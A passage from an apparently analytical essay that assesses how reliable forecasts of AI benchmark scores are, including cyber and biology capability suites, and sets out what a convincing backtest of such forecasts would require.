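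The benchmarks also provide fewer separate tests than they appear to, because the same models take all of them. Pimpale and colleagues cite research in which the first principal component explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. If the errors on n benchmarks all have a correlation of r with each other, they carry as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent tests. Six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 tests.

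Overall scores are also easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who could predict language models' aggregate performance on BIG-Bench from their compute, but not their performance on individual tasks. A dangerous capability suite is often closer to an individual task, so its scores may be harder to predict.

Finally, the whole record contains one large change in training method, the arrival of reasoning models. The 38 models in the backtest came out before or just as the first reasoning model appeared, so the test could not show how the six methods handle such a change. The forecasts then covered a period in which reasoning models dominated. The hacking forecasts from this period were too low, including the two for Cybench and both of AISI's trends in cyber time horizons, which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded. The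 same shift in training probably contributed to all of these misses, so they are not independent evidence that hacking forecasts are always too low. Outside hacking, forecasts missed in both directions. The plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons was too low, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, below the forecasts of 87% and 88%.

### What a convincing backtest would need

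The most useful addition would be an archive of scores as first published, with the dates and every later correction. Anthropic's three values for Claude Opus 4.5 on Cybench show why the corrections matter. An analyst who uses today's corrected figures to test a forecast from January 2026 gives the method information that nobody had at the time.

Evaluators would also have to run old and new models with the same scaffold and token budget, on suites chosen before anyone knew how the scores would develop, including suites where scores later stalled. For biology, developers or government institutes would have to run the test themselves, because outsiders can't see many of the scores. They could publish the projection errors without publishing the scores.

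Each test window should be as long as the planning time. If safeguards take a year to build, the analyst needs to know the errors of forecasts made a year ahead. Comparable scores go back only to about 2023, and fitting uses the first year or so, which leaves two or three one-year windows that don't overlap. Overlapping windows give more error measurements but little more evidence, since one surprising model affects all of them.

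An analyst who publishes ranges should test those too. Suppose someone's 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time. In five independent tests, there is still a 19% chance that at least four intervals contain it, which would look like good calibration. In ten tests, the chance that at least eight do is 5%. Three benchmarks with related errors, as in Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, are far too few to distinguish well-calibrated intervals from ones this inaccurate.

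Tests of a projection method should report errors in months as well as points. A 16-point miss on Cybench sounds moderate, but it equals seven months, more than half of a one-year planning period. Near the benchmark's ceiling, a seven-month error might amount to only two or three points.

Forecasts published in advance are stronger evidence than any backtest, since nobody can adjust the method after seeing the answer. Pimpale and colleagues released their code and data along with their forecasts, so others can rerun the method with later scores and add new freeze dates. An evaluator with a private suite could record a projection and an interval for the next frontier model before testing it, alongside the "no change" and straight-line forecasts, then publish them all with the result.
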